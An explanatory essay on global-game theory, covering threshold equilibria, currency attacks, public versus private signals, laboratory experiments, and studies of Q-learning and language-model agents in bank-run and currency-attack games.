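Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the cutoff is x, the share of agents with lower signals is Φ((x − θ)/σ). For the marginal agent, (x − θ)/σ is itself a standard normal variable, so applying Φ to it gives a share that is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

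The attack succeeds if the share of attackers is at least θ*, the greatest strength at which the regime falls. An evenly spread share is at least θ* with probability 1 − θ*. The marginal agent is indifferent between attacking and staying out, so this probability must equal the cost:

1 − θ* = c, or θ* = 1 − c

The threshold θ* does not depend on the amount of noise. Noise affects only the cutoff signal, θ* + σ · Φ⁻¹(θ*), which moves towards θ* as the noise shrinks. When everyone knew θ, both outcomes were possible for any θ between 0 and 1, whatever the cost. With private signals, the cost affects which outcome occurs. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 saves every regime with a strength between 0.5 and 0.6. The single outcome can also be bad for the agents. At a strength of 0.8 and a cost of 0.4, each would gain 0.6 if they all attacked, but almost all of them stay out.

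Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, call the marginal agent's belief Laplacian, after Laplace, who proposed treating unknown events as equally likely. They note that an agent can play the equilibrium, or close to it, without any chain of reasoning. It estimates θ from its signal, assumes that every share of attackers is equally likely, and picks the better action. Agents who follow this rule in the example attack below 0.6 instead of 0.625.

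The shortcut makes the theory much more believable as a description of real agents. Three rounds of reasoning, which is about as far as most people get in guessing games, still don't determine what an agent should do at any signal between 0.26 and 0.85. With less noise, each round settles a smaller range of signals, so the full chain takes more rounds as the agents become better informed.

### Risk dominance and currency attacks

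Carlsson and van Damme (1993) introduced global games in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*. They proved that in games with two players and two actions, the deletion process leaves only the risk-dominant choice as the noise vanishes.

To see why, suppose that staying together in the two-agent fund pays y instead of always paying 3, and that each agent sees y with a slight error. Withdrawing still pays 2, and staying alone still pays 0 unless y is so high that the fund can pay an agent that stays alone. An agent whose signal is at the cutoff thinks the other's signal is equally likely to be above or below it, so staying pays half of y on average. That equals the 2 from withdrawing when y is 4, so the cutoff is 4. If y is 3, both agents withdraw, even though each is nearly certain that staying together would pay more.

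*Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (Morris and Shin, 1998) applied the idea to currency pegs. Each speculator can pay a fee to bet against the currency, and profits if the government abandons the peg. The government's cost of defending the peg rises with the share of speculators attacking and falls as the economy gets stronger. Under common knowledge, a currency can be "ripe for attack", meaning the peg survives if speculators expect it to and breaks if they don't. The European Exchange Rate Mechanism had been in this state for at least two years before its crisis in the early 1990s, and the Mexican peso for perhaps a year. Theories with two equilibria couldn't explain why the attacks came when they did. When speculators have private signals about the economy's strength, the peg breaks if that strength falls below a single critical level.

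The marginal agent's belief helps to explain why Morris and Shin's formula for this state in the limit of very small noise was wrong. Suppose the government pegs its currency at 1.00 and a speculator pays 0.03 to attack. Morris and Shin assumed that the marginal speculator gives the attack even odds, which implies that the peg breaks when the currency's market value is below 0.94. But the marginal speculator considers every share of attackers equally likely, so it gives even odds only if the government abandons the peg when half of the speculators attack. If a third of them can break the peg, the marginal speculator gives the attack a two-thirds chance, and the peg breaks below 0.955. If two-thirds are needed, the peg breaks only below 0.91. The economist Frank Heinemann published the corrected formula in 2000 (recounted in Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels 2001, *Speculative Attacks and Financial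 Architecture*).

The correction reverses one of Morris and Shin's policy conclusions, that the amount of money available to speculators hardly matters when they are well informed. It does matter under the corrected formula, because when speculators have more money, a smaller share of them can break the peg, and each of them knows this.

### How public information can bring back both outcomes

Suppose the agents also see a public signal z, which is θ plus an error that is the same for everyone. The precision of a signal is 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation. Write αx for the precision of the private signals and αz for that of the public one. Angeletos shows that the threshold θ* must then satisfy

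(αz/√αx) · (z − θ*) + Φ⁻¹(θ*) = √(1 + αz/αx) · Φ⁻¹(1 − c)

Without a public signal, αz is zero and this reduces to θ* = 1 − c. Otherwise, as θ* rises, the first term on the left falls at the rate αz/√αx, while the second rises at a rate of at least √(2π), or about 2.5. If the second term always wins, the left side rises steadily and equals the right side only once. There is therefore a single equilibrium, whatever the public signal turns out to be, if

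αz/√αx ≤ √(2π)

If the ratio is any higher, some public signals allow several thresholds.

In the example, the private signals have a standard deviation of 0.1, so there is only one equilibrium as long as the public signal's standard deviation is at least 0.2. If the public signal's standard deviation is instead 0.1 and its value is 0.6, the regime falls at almost any strength below 1 in one equilibrium and survives at almost any strength above 0 in another.

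The marginal agent's belief explains the change. In the aggressive equilibrium, agents attack unless their private signals are above about 1.44. The marginal agent, whose signal is at that threshold, knows that the public signal was 0.6, so it concludes that its own signal is unusually high. It expects nearly everyone else to have a lower signal and to attack. It no longer considers every share of attackers equally likely, and its belief supports the aggressive equilibrium. In the peaceful equilibrium, the marginal agent has an unusually low signal and expects nearly everyone else to stay out.

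Better private information works the other way. The more accurate its own signal is, the less an agent relies on the public one, and the less it can tell about how its signal compares with the others'. With a public standard deviation of 0.1, a single equilibrium returns once the private standard deviation falls to 0.025. Agents can therefore be almost perfectly informed about the regime and still have only one equilibrium, although they would have two if they were perfectly informed. (Public signals also influence agents when there is only one equilibrium, because each agent uses them to predict the others.)

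The condition complicates the advice that Morris and Shin gave governments in 1998. They argued that a prominent public announcement could calm speculators by restoring common knowledge that the economy is sound. They attributed the success of the Clinton administration's $40 billion rescue package for Mexico more to its very public nature than to its size. But common knowledge of a strength between 0 and 1 allows both outcomes, so an announcement can make calm possible where private doubt had ruled it out, but can't guarantee it.

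### Thresholds in experiments with people

In theory, almost any behavior is possible in the middle range when people have public information, while people with private signals should all switch at the same point. *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) reports a test of this in 25 sessions with 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona.

Each session had 15 participants, who made ten choices in each of 16 rounds. The safe option paid 20 in one half of the session and 50 in the other. The risky option paid Y, a random number from 10 to 90, if enough people chose it, and nothing otherwise. Fewer people had to choose it when Y was higher. In most sessions, ten had to choose it when Y was 40 and five when Y was 60. In 13 sessions everyone saw Y, and in the other 12 each person saw a private number within 10 of it.

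About 92% of the participants' choices in a round fitted a sensible threshold strategy, with no significant difference between the two kinds of session. The table shows the average thresholds in the last four rounds of each half, for the most common version of the game:

| | Safe option pays 20 | Safe option pays 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest threshold possible with public information | 20 | 50 |
| Predicted with public information, as private noise vanishes | 44 | 64 |
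| Observed with public information | 37.8 | 52.6 |
| Predicted with private information | 41.8 | 66.0 |
| Observed with private information | 42.0 | 57.0 |

Behaviour stayed predictable when information was public. Within a session, one value of Y nearly always separated the failed attempts from the successful ones. Groups with public information settled on different values, from about 33 to 48 when the safe option paid 20, but groups with private information varied almost as much. Public information mainly made people more willing to choose the risky option, which lowered the value of Y at which that option succeeded by about 2.5 points. In the currency interpretation, this means slightly more frequent attacks.

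As the theory predicts, thresholds rose when the safe option paid more and when success required more people, but participants usually took the risk at a lower threshold than it predicts. With public information, their choices fitted a simpler rule well, which was to assume that each of the others would choose the risky option with probability two-thirds. Heinemann and colleagues warn that they derived this number from the data, so the good fit isn't a fair test of the rule.

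In *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*, Szkup and Trevino varied the accuracy of the private signals. They had 202 students at New York University play in fixed pairs for 50 rounds. The risky action cost 18 and paid θ if both players took it, or if θ was at least 100. The value of θ came from a normal distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 50. Under risk dominance, players take the risky action when θ is above 36. The pair does best if both players take it whenever θ is above 18.

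| Standard deviation of the signal's error | Predicted threshold | Observed | Observed when players also reported beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (both see θ) | no single prediction | 22.1 | not tested |
| 1 | 35.3 | 27.6 | 19.2 |
| 10 | 28.3 | 40.2 | 28.8 |
| 20 | 18.7 | 35.8 | 40.7 |

In theory, players should become more cautious as their signals improve. Players with poor signals should rely on their prior knowledge that θ averages 50, well above the cost. Players with accurate signals know less about how their signal compares with their partner's. The students were instead boldest with accurate signals, and earned an average of 34.5 a round, compared with the 23.6 that equilibrium play would have brought.

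The players' reported beliefs suggest why. They estimated θ fairly well, but they expected their partners to take the risk more often than the theory implies when signals were accurate, and less often when signals were poor. Szkup and Trevino call this over-optimism and over-pessimism. Those terms are a little misleading, because the players' expectations were close to what their partners did. People seem to treat doubt about the fundamental as a sign that others will hold back, and clarity as a sign that they won't. The difference between public and private information in the earlier experiment also fits this explanation.

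Pairs coordinate more easily than large groups do, and playing 50 rounds with the same partner could have built trust. But Szkup and Trevino found similarly bold thresholds when players had accurate signals and a new partner every round.

These experiments don't show whether people follow the chain of reasoning or just assume that every share of others choosing an action is equally likely, since both lead to the same choice when all players have the same payoffs. *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games* (Heinemann, 2024) separated the two explanations by giving players different payoffs. The global-game solution predicted choices poorly and got the direction of some effects wrong. Cognitive hierarchy models did better, and the equal-likelihood assumption predicted choices best.

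### Objections to the theory

One objection is that the outcome can depend on details of the noise that nobody can observe. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner (2003) proved in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* that vanishing noise still leaves a single outcome with any number of players and actions, but which outcome may depend on the shape of the noise. The shape doesn't matter in games like the attack on the regime, with two actions and the same payoffs for everyone, and they give conditions under which it doesn't matter in larger games. Even in these cases, applying the theory requires assuming that the doubt comes from small private errors, and by Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem the prediction depends on that assumption.

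It is also hard to identify the signals in a real market, and so to tell whether the public ones are too precise for a single equilibrium. In *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2007) list this among criticisms of the theory and respond by looking for conditions on the agents' beliefs that guarantee a single outcome without comparing the precision of public and private signals.

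A more damaging criticism on the same list is that when traders act on private information, the price reveals some of it to everyone, so better private information also creates better public information. Suppose the price always has the same standard deviation as a private signal, σ. The ratio in the uniqueness condition is then 1/σ, which exceeds 2.5 once σ is below 0.4 and keeps growing as traders learn more. Better private information therefore brings back both equilibria instead of removing one. The objection applies only if agents can see the price before they commit. It doesn't apply to depositors who must all decide overnight, because they have no such signal.

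A regime's own actions can have the same effect. When a central bank raises interest rates to defend its currency, every speculator learns something about its strength and knows that the others have seen the increase too. In *Public Communication in Regime Change games*, Lukyanov and Makhmudova (2025) model a regime and an opposition leader who both know θ and can shift citizens' private signals with propaganda. Some citizens, the partisans, always attack. Without propaganda, there is still a single threshold, which rises from 0.6 to 0.64 in the example above if a tenth of the citizens are partisans. With propaganda, a regime on the brink of collapse does best to spend nothing on it, while the opposition does spend. The model assumes that citizens take their signals at face value, so it leaves out what they could learn about the regime's strength by asking why it sent a message.

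## AI agents in bank-run and currency-attack games

Global-game theory predicts a single outcome when agents have slightly noisy private signals of the fundamental, even if common knowledge of it would allow two outcomes. Experiments with language-model agents fit that prediction well. They disagreed when they all knew the fundamental, but followed a common rule when each had its own noisy signal. Q-learning agents coordinated without noise, but they learned to avoid whichever choice sometimes turned out badly, even when it had a higher average payoff.

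### What an investor has to expect before it stays

In the mutual fund of Anand and colleagues, 30 of the 50 investors choose between redeeming for 1 and staying, and the other 20 always stay. To pay each investor who redeems, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, and the investors who stay bear the loss. If the fundamental is θ and W other investors redeem, staying pays

2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

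The fraction is 1 if nobody redeems. It falls slowly at first, to 0.94 with ten redemptions, and then faster, to 0.83 with 20 and 0.65 with 29. The fundamental at which staying starts to pay therefore depends on what an investor expects of the other 29:

| Expectation about the other 29 | Who reasons this way | Staying pays if θ is above |
|---|---|---|
| None will redeem | An optimist | 0.500 |
| Each will toss a fair coin | A level-1 investor | 0.558 |
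| Every number of redemptions from 0 to 29 is equally likely | The marginal investor in a global game | 0.572 |
| All will redeem | A pessimist | 0.764 |

Between 0.5 and 0.764, everyone staying and everyone redeeming are both equilibria. With private signals, the theory predicts a single threshold of 0.572.

The level-1 investor and the marginal investor both expect 14.5 redemptions. The level-1 investor treats the choices of the 29 other investors as coin tosses, so it sees only about a 1% chance of more than 20 redemptions, while the marginal investor sees a 30% chance. Because large numbers of redemptions do the most damage, the marginal investor needs a slightly better fundamental to stay invested. With only one other investor, the two beliefs would be identical.

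### How Q-learning agents settle on one threshold

When Q-learning investors could see the fundamental, all 30 redeemed below a certain value and stayed invested above it, in run after run. Anand and colleagues identify this value as the level-1 threshold of 0.558. However, they tested fundamentals 0.025 apart, so their results only place the switch between 0.55 and 0.575. That range also includes 0.572, the threshold for the other belief, so the experiment can't show which belief better describes the investors' behaviour.

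The training schedule probably explains why the investors behaved as if the others were tossing coins. Every investor acts at random at the start of training, so each one first learns the best response to random play. Random moves become rarer later, but by then the investors have developed the same habits. Each habit is a best response to the others, so no investor would earn a higher reward by changing.

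Yang's *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises* (2024) found a similar rule in a currency-attack game between two Q-learning agents. Yang describes it as the first study of how interacting AI speculators can generate self-fulfilling crises. The results here come from the November 2024 version, which Yang revised in June 2026. The game uses the payoffs that Szkup and Trevino used with students. Attacking costs 18 and usually fails unless both agents attack, while not attacking pays nothing.

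Yang ran 1,000 sessions for each setting. In each, two agents learned from scratch until their choices stopped changing or they reached a maximum number of rounds. When θ stayed the same throughout a session, the agents nearly always ended up attacking if θ was well above the risk-dominant threshold of 36 and rarely attacked if it was below.

Yang's agents play thousands of rounds at the same value of the fundamental, θ, so they can learn the payoff from attacking through their rewards. This makes the result closer to a test of behaviour when both agents know θ, although Yang presents it as coordination without any information about θ.

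The threshold also depended on how the agents learned. It rose to about 40 when Yang raised the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1. When random exploration died out almost immediately, the agents rarely learned to attack.

### Why identical language models disagreed

Language-model investors in the fund coordinated perfectly when θ was below 0.5 or above 0.764. Between those values, some redeemed and some stayed, although they had the same model, prompt and information. Anand and colleagues had set the model's output randomness to zero, so the only differences between investors came from tiny numerical variations in how the computers processed each call. These variations were enough to lead the model to different conclusions.

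When the researchers sorted the investors' written reasoning by what it assumed about the others, they found four categories at a fundamental of 0.55:

| Belief about the other investors | What staying would pay | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| They will settle on the outcome that is best for everyone | 1.10 | Stay |
| They will settle on the safe outcome | 0.72 | Redeem |
| Each is equally likely to redeem or stay | 0.99 | Redeem |
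| No belief, only a wish to avoid the worst case | 0.72 at worst | Redeem |

Each investor chose sensibly given its belief. The researchers found that investors also correctly identified, at each fundamental, the number of redemptions by others above which staying becomes a mistake. This cutoff rises with the fundamental, from 13.3 at 0.55 to 26.7 at 0.7, and more investors expected the others to stay at higher fundamentals.

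The investors had no reason to choose one belief over another. An investor that knew how the experiment worked would have expected the others to disagree. Only those that assumed even odds came close to that expectation, usually because they admitted they didn't know what the others would do.

The close match between beliefs and choices is partly a product of the method. The language model that extracted the beliefs was told each investor's decision and instructed to find the one belief that had determined it. A second prompt contained a request for a small number of categories and a list of suggestions. An investor that wavered between several beliefs would therefore appear in the results as having held one.

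In a summary for general readers, Anand and colleagues write that language models, unlike human investors, don't naturally share conventions that would help them coordinate, but their experiment included no human investors for comparison. In the experiments of Heinemann and colleagues, groups of people settled on common thresholds, but they played many rounds and could learn from the results, while each language-model investor decided only once.

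### How private signals brought language models into line

In another version, the investors did not see θ. The prompt described every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely and gave each investor a private signal of θ with a random error of up to 0.01 or 0.05. At both noise levels, the share of language-model investors who redeemed was close to the theory's prediction.

Anand and colleagues again examined the investors' reasoning at a fundamental of 0.55, this time with signal errors of up to 0.05. All 30 investors now held the same kind of belief, that the others would redeem if their signals were below some cutoff. To predict whether the others would redeem, each investor therefore had to estimate their signals from its own. The suggested categories hadn't included this kind of belief, so the sorting method is less likely to have created the agreement.

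Sixteen investors redeemed and 14 stayed. Anand and colleagues attribute the split to differences in the signals. With a cutoff of 0.572, though, about 72% of signals, or 21 to 22 out of 30, should be low enough to trigger a redemption. A count of 16 or fewer would happen by chance only about one time in 40. The investors may have used a slightly lower cutoff, such as the level-1 value of 0.558, but one round is too little data to tell.

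Knowing less about the fundamental thus made the investors' beliefs about each other more alike. When everyone knew θ, the prompt contained no hint about how to predict the others. A description of the signals suggests looking for the cutoff at which an investor is indifferent.

The model may also have recognised the method from its training data. Some of its reasoning explicitly identified the situation as a global game, and a prompt with a flat prior and independent errors of a known size closely resembles the textbook version. Recognising the game helps the model choose the right calculation, but the threshold still depends on the numbers of investors and the cost of selling assets. An investor in a real fund isn't told how wrong other investors' information might be.

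Anand and colleagues give two replies to the objection that the agents relied on recall. The investors split when they all knew θ, and they still split when a neutral prompt replaced the fund with "participants" choosing Action A or Action B. Under the neutral prompt, however, fewer chose the equivalent of redeeming, and more expected the others to choose the best joint outcome. Anand and colleagues suspect that mentioning money triggers a caution that models acquire from training on human feedback. A third prompt described the scenario in dollars without formulas, and the results barely differed from the original ones.

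None of this addresses the version with noisy signals, where recall is most likely. The alternative prompts covered only the case in which investors knew θ, so they don't show whether investors with noisy signals would still have found the cutoff in a less familiar setting. A better test might use games with no published solutions, like Zhang and Sarkar's guessing games.

The main results also come from a single model, DeepSeek's R1-0528, and three rounds per condition. In a June 2025 draft, Anand and colleagues tested several language models, with and without explicit reasoning, which gives some reassurance about the choice of model. All of them failed to coordinate somewhere in the middle range when selling assets was very costly. When selling cost less, they redeemed almost exclusively when the fundamental was too weak to justify staying. With explicit reasoning, models generally produced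 fewer harmful redemptions, but their behaviour varied more between rounds.

Newer models might do better or worse. The prompt also matters, since it never told the investors that the others were language models. Kim found that many models changed their guesses when told that their opponents were AI, and an investor told that it faced copies of itself might have more reason to expect them all to stay.

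### Why Q-learning agents avoid the risky choice

In the experiments so far, the payoff from staying depended only on the fundamental and the other investors. Anand and colleagues then added default risk. Before any loss from redemptions, the fund now paid its full return of 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise. This left the average payoff unchanged, so an investor who cares only about averages should not change its behaviour. The language-model investors calculated averages and behaved almost exactly as they had before. At a fundamental of 0.55, they estimated that staying becomes a mistake at 13.6 redemptions on average, close to the correct 13.3.

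The Q-learning investors redeemed far more often, even at fundamentals where staying was the better choice whatever the others did. At a fundamental of 0.8, if nobody redeems, staying pays 2 four times out of five and nothing when there is a default, for an average of 1.6. Each new reward moves the investor's estimate a tenth of the way towards that reward, so five defaults in a row lower it from 1.6 to 0.94. Redeeming always pays 1, so the investor switches to redeeming.

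Five defaults in a row happen about once in 3,900 tries. If all 25 fundamentals came up equally often, about 20,000 of the 500,000 training rounds would have been at this one, so nearly every investor would have had five defaults in a row at some point. An investor that has switched to redeeming learns about staying only from its random moves, which become rarer as training continues. Its redemptions also hurt those who stay. If all the others redeem, staying pays an average of 1.05, and a single default is enough to push an estimate at that level below 1.

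Psychologists and economists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid won't sit on a cold one either. Anand and colleagues tested this explanation by raising the payoff in a default from 0 to 0.75 and lowering the payoff without a default to keep the average the same. Investors then began to stay at fundamentals about 0.2 lower. Investors with lower learning rates also took longer to give up on staying. The problem got worse in a version where the fund could run out of cash, because investors who stayed were then certain to get nothing, while those who redeemed might still be paid.

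Noisy signals had a milder effect of the same kind. With errors of up to 0.01, Q-learning investors matched the theory. With errors of up to 0.05, they redeemed too often, because investors with low signals left, which reduced the rewards for those who stayed. But redemptions levelled off with some investors still in the fund.

In theory, raising the cost of selling assets from 1.05 to 1.35 per redemption should move the private-signal threshold from about 0.51 to 0.61. Language-model investors did redeem more, much as predicted. The cost made little difference to Q-learning investors facing default risk and precise signals, because they redeemed at almost every level of the fundamental.

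### Learning rates and the currency game

The hot stove effect also helps to explain what Yang found when θ changed every round and each agent saw only a noisy signal of it. The table shows the signal above which agents attacked, so a lower number means more attacks. The Q-learning results are for agents with a learning rate of 0.01 and signals sorted into 90 possible values:

| Standard deviation of the signal's error | Theory, private signals | Q-learning agents, private signals | Q-learning agents, public signal | People, private signals |
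|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact) | 35.9 | 35.1 | not tested | 22.1 |
| 1 | 35.9 | 35.6 | 35.0 | 27.6 |
| 10 | 28.0 | 34.1 | 34.3 | 40.2 |
| 20 | 18.3 | 26.8 | 32.4 | 35.8 |

With accurate private signals, the agents came within a point of the theory's prediction. With poor signals, they attacked less often than was in their interest, but still more often than people did. Yang attributes the shortfall to the agents' experience. Suppose one agent attacks at a signal of 25 while the other is still reluctant to attack. The attack fails and the agent loses 18. After enough failures it stops attacking at that signal, so it doesn't find out if the other agent becomes more willing to attack.

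Yang concludes that AI speculators make crises more likely than human speculators do when information is poor, and that regulators should give AI speculators access to accurate private information. Both conclusions depend on the agents' learning rate. At a rate of 0.05, the threshold for attacking was about 37 at every level of accuracy. At a rate of 0.1, it rose from 41 with exact signals to 63 with the least accurate ones. At this higher rate, agents with poor information attacked much less often than people, and better information made them attack more.

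At a learning rate of 0.1, Anand and colleagues' Q-learning investors made the fund more fragile, while Yang's agents made the currency safer. In both games, fast learners gave up on the choice that could fail and took the one with a certain payoff. That choice is redeeming in the fund game and not attacking in the currency game, so the same bias causes a run in one and prevents an attack in the other.

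This complicates the advice of Anand and colleagues that regulators should find out which kinds of AI investors use. They also recommend collecting information on how firms train these systems, which Yang's results suggest may matter just as much. A regulator that knew only that two firms used Q-learning couldn't predict whether better information would make their agents more or less likely to attack.

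### Public signals and irrelevant noise

Yang also gave both agents the same noisy signal. In theory, this allows many thresholds, because each agent can do well by matching whatever threshold the other uses. The agents nevertheless learned similar thresholds in all 1,000 sessions. With the poorest signals, the standard deviation of their thresholds was 1.7 when the signal was public and 0.8 when it was private. Yang sees a trade-off for regulators, since a poor public signal led to fewer attacks than a poor private one (a threshold of 32.4 instead of 26.8) but made the agents less predictable. The loss of predictability looks small compared with the range of thresholds the theory allows.

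A simple rule accounts for most of the public-signal results. An agent that expects the other to attack half the time should attack if it expects θ to be above about 36. Since θ averages 50, a low signal probably understates it when the signal is unreliable, so the agent should then attack at a somewhat lower signal. The rule gives signal thresholds of about 36.0, 35.4 and 33.5 for errors with standard deviations of 1, 10 and 20. The agents' actual thresholds were each about one point lower. The agents seem to have kept assuming that the other would attack half the time, even though both saw the same signal and could have learned to rely on that.

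People reacted differently in the experiment by Heinemann and colleagues, where public information made them more willing to take the risk. But the participants saw the exact payoff, so their results can't be compared directly with those of agents that share a noisy signal.

When agents had a private and a public signal of equal accuracy, the public one influenced them more. When the signals were least accurate and sorted into only ten values, the public signal had about four and a half times the effect of the private one on an agent's decision to attack. With 90 values the ratio fell to about 1.2, and with accurate signals the two had practically the same effect.

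Yang claims that Q-learning agents mistake noise for information. In the sessions behind this claim, agents saw a random number that had nothing to do with θ. When both saw the same number, they attacked regardless of its value. Yang interprets this as coordinating on irrelevant news, but agents that ignored the number would do the same. An agent with no information about θ does better by attacking, even if the other agent never attacks. About 16% of the time, θ is above 100 and an agent can succeed alone, so attacking alone brings in 20 on average, slightly more than the cost of 18.

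The result for private random numbers is better evidence. Some agents learned to attack when their number was low and hold back when it was high, although holding back could only cost them money. They may have stopped attacking at certain numbers after a few unlucky attempts, which would be another case of the hot stove effect.

### Whether AI makes crises more abrupt

The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises* (2025) that AI could make the change from calm to crisis more sudden. As Anand and colleagues summarise it, their argument uses a global game and rests on the claim that AI systems process information better and act faster than people, and rely on the same data.

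Better information processing makes private signals more precise. In the mutual fund, this leaves the threshold at 0.572 but narrows the range around it in which some investors redeem and others stay. With errors of up to 0.05, the share of investors who redeem should rise from none to all as the fundamental falls from 0.62 to 0.52. With errors of up to 0.01, the rise should occur between 0.58 and 0.56. A small piece of bad news could then lead all the active investors to redeem.

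Both kinds of investor behaved this way when errors were at most 0.01, which supports the argument up to that point. But when language-model investors knew the fundamental exactly, their redemptions were partial across much of the range from 0.5 to 0.764. Their behaviour changed most abruptly when they had a little private noise rather than none. In Yang's game, better signals also raised or lowered the threshold, depending on the learning rate.

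Agents that rely on the same data share the same errors, so their private signals become more like a public one. According to the theory, a single error can then mislead every agent at once, and a sufficiently precise public signal can bring back the second equilibrium, so that a run can start merely because agents expect one.

The Q-learning results support only the concern that agents will move together. Investors who all saw the fundamental redeemed or stayed as a group, but they switched at a predictable point, and there was no evidence that they could jump between equilibria without a change in the fundamental. They had also trained together, whereas agents from competing firms might have learned different behavior before they first interact. Language-model investors didn't move together even when they had identical data. Neither experiment tested the most realistic case, in which agents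 share some data and also have some of their own.

Speed played no part in either experiment, because all the agents chose at the same moment. In a real run, fast agents could leave before a central bank has time to lend to the fund, or before slower investors see that most of the others have stayed. Q-learning agents could act this quickly and still be slow to change strategy, since they need many new rewards to unlearn an old one. Testing the argument about speed would require a game in which some agents can move earlier than others and everyone can see who has already left.

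## Public signals and why agents overreact to them

An agent that reads a public forecast learns something about both the fundamental and what the other agents have read. If it wants to act as they do, it uses the forecast to predict their actions as well as to estimate the fundamental, so it relies on the forecast more than the forecast's accuracy warrants. Economists call this overreaction, although every agent may be perfectly rational. In global games, a precise public signal can bring back a second equilibrium, but overreaction happens even when the equilibrium is unique.

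### From the accurate weight to the equilibrium weight

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, built the standard model on Keynes's newspaper competition. Many agents each choose a number. Each wants its number to be close to the fundamental θ and also, with weight r between 0 and 1, close to the average of the others' numbers. Its best choice is

a = (1 − r) × (expected θ) + r × (expected average choice)

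A firm setting a price is in a similar position if it wants to follow economic conditions without straying far from its competitors' prices.

Each agent sees a public signal y and a private signal x, with precisions α and β, and knows nothing else about θ. If it cared only about θ, it would give the public signal a weight of f = α/(α + β). Now suppose all the others give the public signal a weight of w. Their private errors cancel out in the average, so the average choice is wy + (1 − w)θ. Substituting this into the formula for the best choice gives the agent's own weight on y, which is f + rw(1 − f). In equilibrium this must equal w, so

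w = α / (α + β(1 − r))

Agents therefore act as if the precision of their private signals were multiplied by 1 − r. If the two signals are equally precise and r is 0.5, an agent that cared only about accuracy would put a weight of 0.5 on the public signal, but in equilibrium agents put a weight of 0.667 on it.

The extra weight comes from higher-order beliefs. Suppose the public signal is 100 and an agent's private signal is 110. The agent expects θ to be 105. It also expects the others' private signals to average 105, so it expects their average estimate of θ to be 102.5, halfway between 100 and 105. At the next order the figure is 101.25, and each further order halves the distance to 100. Beliefs of a high enough order depend almost entirely on the public signal. How far an agent overreacts depends on how many of these orders it takes into account:

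| Steps of reasoning | Weight on the public signal | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (chooses its own estimate of θ) | 0.500 | 105.00 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 103.75 |
| 3 | 0.656 | 103.44 |
| No limit | 0.667 | 103.33 |

The effect reverses when choices are strategic substitutes. Agents that want to avoid doing what the others do rely too much on their private signals, because those signals make their choices differ from the others'.

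### When a better public signal does harm

No agent in this model could do better by reacting less, so any cost falls on the group. Morris and Shin assume that agents gain from matching the average only at one another's expense. These gains and losses cancel out, and the group's welfare depends only on how close the choices are to θ. The average squared error is

w²/α + (1 − w)²/β

This is smallest when w equals the accurate weight f, and it rises equally fast on either side. Having no public signal is equivalent to a weight of zero. A public signal is therefore worse than none exactly when agents give it more than twice the weight that its accuracy warrants. With r at 0.75 and a private precision of 1, this happens when the public precision is below one half:

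| Public precision | Accurate weight | Equilibrium weight | Average squared error in equilibrium | Error with the accurate weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/8 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| 1/2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

Morris and Shin concluded that when private agents are already very well informed, officials should publish more only if they can be very precise. Many readers took this as an argument against central bank transparency. Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, argued that the model supports the opposite view. A slightly better public signal lowers welfare only if α is below (2r − 1)(1 − r)β. This threshold peaks at β/8, when r is 0.75, so welfare can fall only if private signals are more than eight times as precise as the public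 one (a public error with a standard deviation at least 2.8 times as large). This seems unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on forecasting than any single firm. Svensson also showed that a public signal at least as precise as the private ones is always better than none.

Morris, Shin and Tong, in a reply of the same name, accepted both points. But they noted that a public signal needs a precision of (2r − 1)β to be better than none, which is close to β when agents care mostly about matching. They also questioned the assumption that errors are independent, since agents may all have absorbed the same mistaken conventional wisdom. In their example, part of every private error is shared, and the central bank has two equally accurate sources, one affected by the shared error and one independent of it. With r at 0.5, publishing the best estimate from both sources leaves an average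 squared error of 0.39. Publishing only the independent source leaves 0.35, although that announcement is half as precise. Svensson replied that the bank's first source might well be an average of what agents already know, which would make it more accurate. Publishing the best estimate from both sources would then reduce the error to 0.20. The example suggests that when AI agents rely on the same data, a public signal helps most if it comes from a different source.

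*Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) gives a more general account by comparing how much agents want to coordinate with how much coordination would be best for the group. Strategic complements always make choices more sensitive to public information, which makes total activity more volatile, but this is wasteful only if agents want more coordination than is best for the group. In Morris and Shin's model, the group gains nothing from coordination. In Michael Woodford's version, the group benefits when agents' choices match, and more precise public information always helps.

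Other changes to the model make disclosure look worse. James and Lawler (2007) assume that a central bank can also act on its information through policy, and find that the bank should then never publish that information. In *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* (2025), agents want to match particular partners instead of the whole population. Public information helps if the ties between partners are uniformly weak or uniformly strong, but a noisy public signal can do harm if the ties are concentrated on a few hubs. The hubs follow the public signal closely to match one another, and the agents around them match the hubs, so their actions also move away from the fundamental.

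### How people weigh public signals

Cornand and Heinemann (2010), in *Measuring Agents' Reaction to Private and Public Information*, tested the model on 288 participants, mostly students in Strasbourg. The participants played in pairs that changed every round, and the public and private signals were equally accurate. A second set of sessions presented the games in a different order. The table gives the average weight on the public signal, taken from the later rounds where r was above zero:

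| r | Two steps of reasoning | Equilibrium | Observed, main sessions | Observed, different order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.52 | not tested |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

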